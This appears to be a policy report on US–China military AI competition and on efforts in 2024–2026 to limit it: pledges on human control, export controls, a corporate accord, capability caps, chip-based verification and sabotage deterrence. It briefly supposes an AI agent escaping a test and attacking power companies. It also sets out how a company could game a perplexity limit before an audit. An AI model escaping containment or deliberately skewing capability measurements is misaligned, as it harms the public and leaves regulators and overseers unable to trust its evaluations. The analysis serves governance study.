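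### What the Chinese military says and buys

Chinese official documents leave little doubt that the armed forces want AI. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for military applications. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists use this phrase for wars in which AI helps to run reconnaissance, command and uncrewed weapons. Preparing for such wars is one of the military's modernisation goals, alongside better equipment and networks. These documents show intentions, which may not be fulfilled. The Pentagon's documents from the same years were just as ambitious, and it missed many of its targets.

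Researchers at CSET studied the Chinese military's procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment, including software for analysing intelligence, predicting when machines would break down, and steering uncrewed vehicles. They estimated that the military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. The two counts used different methods, so comparing them does not measure growth. The later study does show that many civilian companies and universities took part. Military AI in China depends heavily on dual-use technology, as it does in the United States.

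Language models appear in the records too. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. In one study, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That gives the planners about 17 seconds per situation, which is too short for serious planning. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. If the report is correct, Anthropic's restrictions did not stop a foreign military from learning from its models.

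These records show what the Chinese military is trying to buy, which is weak evidence of what it can do. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no wartime record to compare with the use of Maven in Iran or guided drones in Ukraine. Another CSET study covered dozens of articles in which Chinese defence experts complained of too little good data, weak networks, and systems that commanders could not trust. American officials have made much the same complaints.

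The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated at the start of the year that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The gap in chips is larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and he expected the difference to grow. Chinese manufacturers also make far fewer AI chips.

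A seven-month lead is short for armed forces. The Pentagon took nearly nine months to add ChatGPT and Grok to a portal for unclassified work, so China could close the gap just by installing new models faster, as Horowitz fears.

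## 2024 to 2026: attempts by governments and companies to limit the race

Rivals that would all prefer a slower race still need a way to commit to one. Since 2024, governments and AI companies have tried promises between leaders, UN talks, export controls and a voluntary accord. Most of these limit how people use AI rather than how fast anyone builds it, and outsiders can check compliance with very few of them.

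| Measure | Who has to comply | What it limits | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | Major military operations | None |
| Pentagon directive 3000.09 | American armed forces | Autonomous weapons | None |
| UN decision, November 2026 | Nobody yet | Autonomous weapons | Undecided |
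| Export-control order, June 2026 | Anthropic | Access to two models | Commerce Department |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Safety procedures | Auditors, but no penalties |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal, November 2026 | Nobody yet | How far AI exceeds human ability | Undecided |

### Promises to keep people in charge

At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures. It leaves both free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack, and those systems could mislead the person making the decision. Both governments probably meant to keep a person in charge anyway, so the statement is weak evidence that rivals will give up something they want. It may still reassure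 them a little, since a government that expects its rival to automate launches has a reason to automate its own.

Presidents Trump and Xi went somewhat further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

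The two halves of that sentence have different consequences. If people must take part in every decision, neither country could use a drone that picks its own targets, but if the rule covers only major operations, both could use thousands of such drones once a general had ordered the attack. Bessent went on to say that no major operation should be launched without human involvement, which suggests the narrower reading. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control, but it described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

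Even a clearly worded agreement would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for its operator to approve each target can differ by a single setting from one that doesn't wait, and an army could change the software the day after an inspection.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued its own rule on autonomous weapons, directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what level is appropriate. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons need no review, including those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

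The directive makes someone responsible for asking whether the weapon works and for signing the decision. But the department enforces the directive itself, can rewrite it at any time, and keeps the reviews private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever stopped a weapon.

International rules for autonomous weapons are at least two years away. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block the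 result.

Governments that want a ban could leave the current talks and write a treaty among themselves, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. More than a hundred states joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Their decisions fit the inevitability claim, but they came nearly three decades after the treaty was written, and most members have stayed.

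The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November, nine days after the Geneva decision, that sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The UN's experts would still have more than a year of drafting left at that point.

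People steer most of today's drones, so creating the command is not a decision to remove human operators. But Horowitz thinks this kind of reorganisation is the hardest for armed forces. It will also make later restraint more difficult, because a command has a budget and officers whose careers depend on its growth. Nuclear weapons programmes were likewise easier to abandon at an early stage.

### A government halts a company

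The American government has shown that it can keep a frontier model off the market, if only briefly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

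Compliance was easy to check because any customer could see whether the models were available. The episode is good evidence that a leading company can be stopped. It also shows how a government can reduce the ground a company usually loses to competitors by stopping, since Anthropic's closest American competitor also faced limits and could not take full advantage.

The order is much weaker evidence that a government can stop development. Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop a company from training the next one, and the order did not apply to Chinese companies. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so a company cannot know in advance what would get its model withdrawn. Because the government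 was also fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell a safety measure from a punishment.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The companies promised four layers of checks, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

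The accord has no penalties, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding", which in practice means that a company that breaks its word risks only embarrassment. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves.

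External audits could still help. An auditor may find that a company has skipped a test it promised to run, and a board that has read the report cannot later claim it did not know. But the accord does not limit the speed of development, and Gan expects the race to continue as before because each company would still gain as much from going faster. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Binding commitments would make the audits more reliable, but they would not slow any company down unless the government also limited development.

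### Limits on how capable AI may become

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate for the next step. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

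A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is how uncertain a language model is about the next fragment of a text. If the model gave the fragments that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four fragments of a text probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛. These multiply to 1/256, whose fourth root is ¼, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that changes smoothly, and it doesn't require harder exam questions each time models improve.

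Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make a model much better at breaking into a network without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore use reinforcement learning to keep making its models more capable.

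A company could easily game the measure. Before a test, it could mix the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments. This would roughly halve every probability and raise the perplexity from 4 to about 8 without making the network less capable. Auditors with direct access to the network would catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but these objections look sound. A mixture of measures, including tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, would be harder to evade. The proposal is currently not binding, and the companies would probably also want the government's approval, since American competition law could treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as collusion.

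### Talks between the United States and China

A limit that covered only American companies would not answer the usual objection about China. The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but so far they have talked more about accidents and testing than about the speed of development.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he kept export controls on chips out of the talks. Four days later, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

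That week's summit in Washington nevertheless produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

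On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

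The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. After the meeting Trump said he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

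A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a serious mistake. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and began attacking Chinese power companies, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick warning would give Chinese officials another explanation and help them stop the agent. But the country with the problem has to report it, which would be embarrassing and would reveal what its AI can do.

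Neither government has offered to slow down. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. The talks therefore show that rivals can cooperate when they give up little by doing so, but not whether they could agree to a pause.

### How good would inspections have to be?

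If the two governments did agree to stop training models above a certain size, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. In the version of Grace's model with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a state should keep to a pause only if it thinks the chance that the other is cheating is below 20 per cent.

Say that American officials start out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that China will cheat. Inspections would catch cheating 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that China is cheating falls to

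(0.4 × 0.2)/(0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) ≈ 12 per cent

and the pause is worth keeping. If inspections caught only half of all cheating, the chance would fall only to 25 per cent, and the officials should abandon the pause. The break-even point is about 63 per cent. Inspections can thus make a pause possible without being anywhere near perfect, but they must be fairly good, and better still if the initial suspicion is greater.

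### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Inspectors could not find a secret program by looking for its code, which fits on a laptop. They could look for the chips that train it. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (each adjustable number, mostly weights) and each fragment of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments needs

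6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A modern chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Training the model in that time would take about 19,000 chips.

Few companies can make such chips, so inspectors could start from the factories' sales records and check that each chip is where its owner says it is. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also confirm its rough location. If the reply comes back within four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may have caused the delay.

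Inspectors could count machines, measure electricity use and examine the cables at declared data centres. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. Limiting the connections between groups would therefore slow large training runs without stopping companies from serving customers.

Yonadav Shavit suggested a more direct check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training. The chips' owner would later hand over the training records, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training. If the resulting weights didn't match the fingerprints, the inspectors would know that the owner had trained something else. The inspectors would be handling the owner's most valuable secrets, so they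 would probably need to repeat the training on sealed computers that both sides trusted.

### Where verification fails

The 19,000 chips in the example would use roughly 30 megawatts, which is normal for a commercial data centre. Satellite images easily reveal a gigawatt site under construction, but they don't show what a 30-megawatt site is used for. If a country declares 100 data centres and cheats in five, inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five. Random visits to declared sites would not detect cheating in an undeclared building.

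A cheat could manage with about 1,600 chips by spreading the same training over three years. Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, the original 90-day run would need only about 2,100 chips after two years. A fixed limit would therefore become looser every year, and negotiators would have to keep lowering it.

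Reinforcement learning is also harder to detect. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which closely resembles serving customers and requires less constant communication between chips. Since companies now rely heavily on this method, checks designed for older training methods could miss much of their progress.

Verification works worst on models that already exist. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the model in the example takes up one terabyte and would fit on a single disk drive, so no inspector could be sure of finding every copy. Running millions of copies would still take many chips, but a few thousand copies working on cyberattacks might be enough to do harm.

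American export controls slow China down, but they also encourage it to make its own chips, which outsiders would find much harder to count than chips bought from American suppliers. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, while it tried to build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

These problems are a reason to start early. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, before deciding whether to use it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon. Someone who finds that view far too gloomy could still want the switch, because it would also help against terrorism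 and would not commit anyone to a pause. But Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions, many about how to make such a system work, so the switch was not ready to use when they wrote.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

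The sabotage would begin with spying to learn how far a project had got. A rival might then secretly corrupt a training run or damage the project's computers, move on to open cyberattacks on the power supply and cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. If each state expected this, none would rush to build superintelligence, so the attacks might never be needed. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this deterrence already existed. To make it more stable, they recommended that states make clear which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid panic.

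The idea has an advantage over a pause that depends on trust, because the threat works against a government that wants to cheat. Fear of the other side's victory is also enough to make it work, even if neither side believes that AI might escape human control.

But the threat may become believable only when it is nearly too late. Suppose a rival's project has a chance *p* of giving it dominance, which would cost the other side 100. An attack on the project has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, and retaliation would cost the attacker 20. Attacking makes sense only when

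*p* × 0.5 × 100 > 20

which means that *p* is above 40 per cent. A government watching a project with a 10 per cent chance of success would be bluffing if it threatened to bomb it. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, the chance might go from 10 to 90 per cent within weeks.

Covert sabotage carries a smaller expected loss. If that loss were only 2, sabotage would make sense at any chance above 4 per cent. It would also be easier to deny and less likely to start a war. But it might delay a project only briefly, and a victim that mistook the damage for a software fault would learn nothing about the attacker's resolve.

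Barnett and Scher worry most that the arrangement is stable only while rivals can see into one another's projects and damage them. Security would have to keep terrorists from stealing a model but still let a foreign state get in. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. In their comparison of possible futures, they rate the danger of war as high under threats of sabotage and medium if governments leave companies mostly alone.

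Sabotage can also make a rival's programme harder to detect. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. A state whose data centre had been bombed would have good reason to put the next one underground or split it among many sites.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, objects to deterrence altogether. It argues that the first state to reach AGI would gain so much that two rivals would each rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first, even if the chance of ruin were 50 per cent. This conclusion is too strong, because even in Grace's table, where defeat is as bad as disaster, neither side wants to build at 50 per cent if it trusts the other not to. A state that launches an unsafe system faces the full risk of ruin, even though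 the rest of the world shares it.

The essay's argument about pre-emption is stronger, although it criticises nuclear-style deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead want states to act before a rival finishes its AI. A government that expects sabotage as it nears success has a reason to hurry, hide its progress and skip the tests that would give its rival more time. Horowitz's doubts about attacking a rival's AI programme also apply to bombing a data centre.
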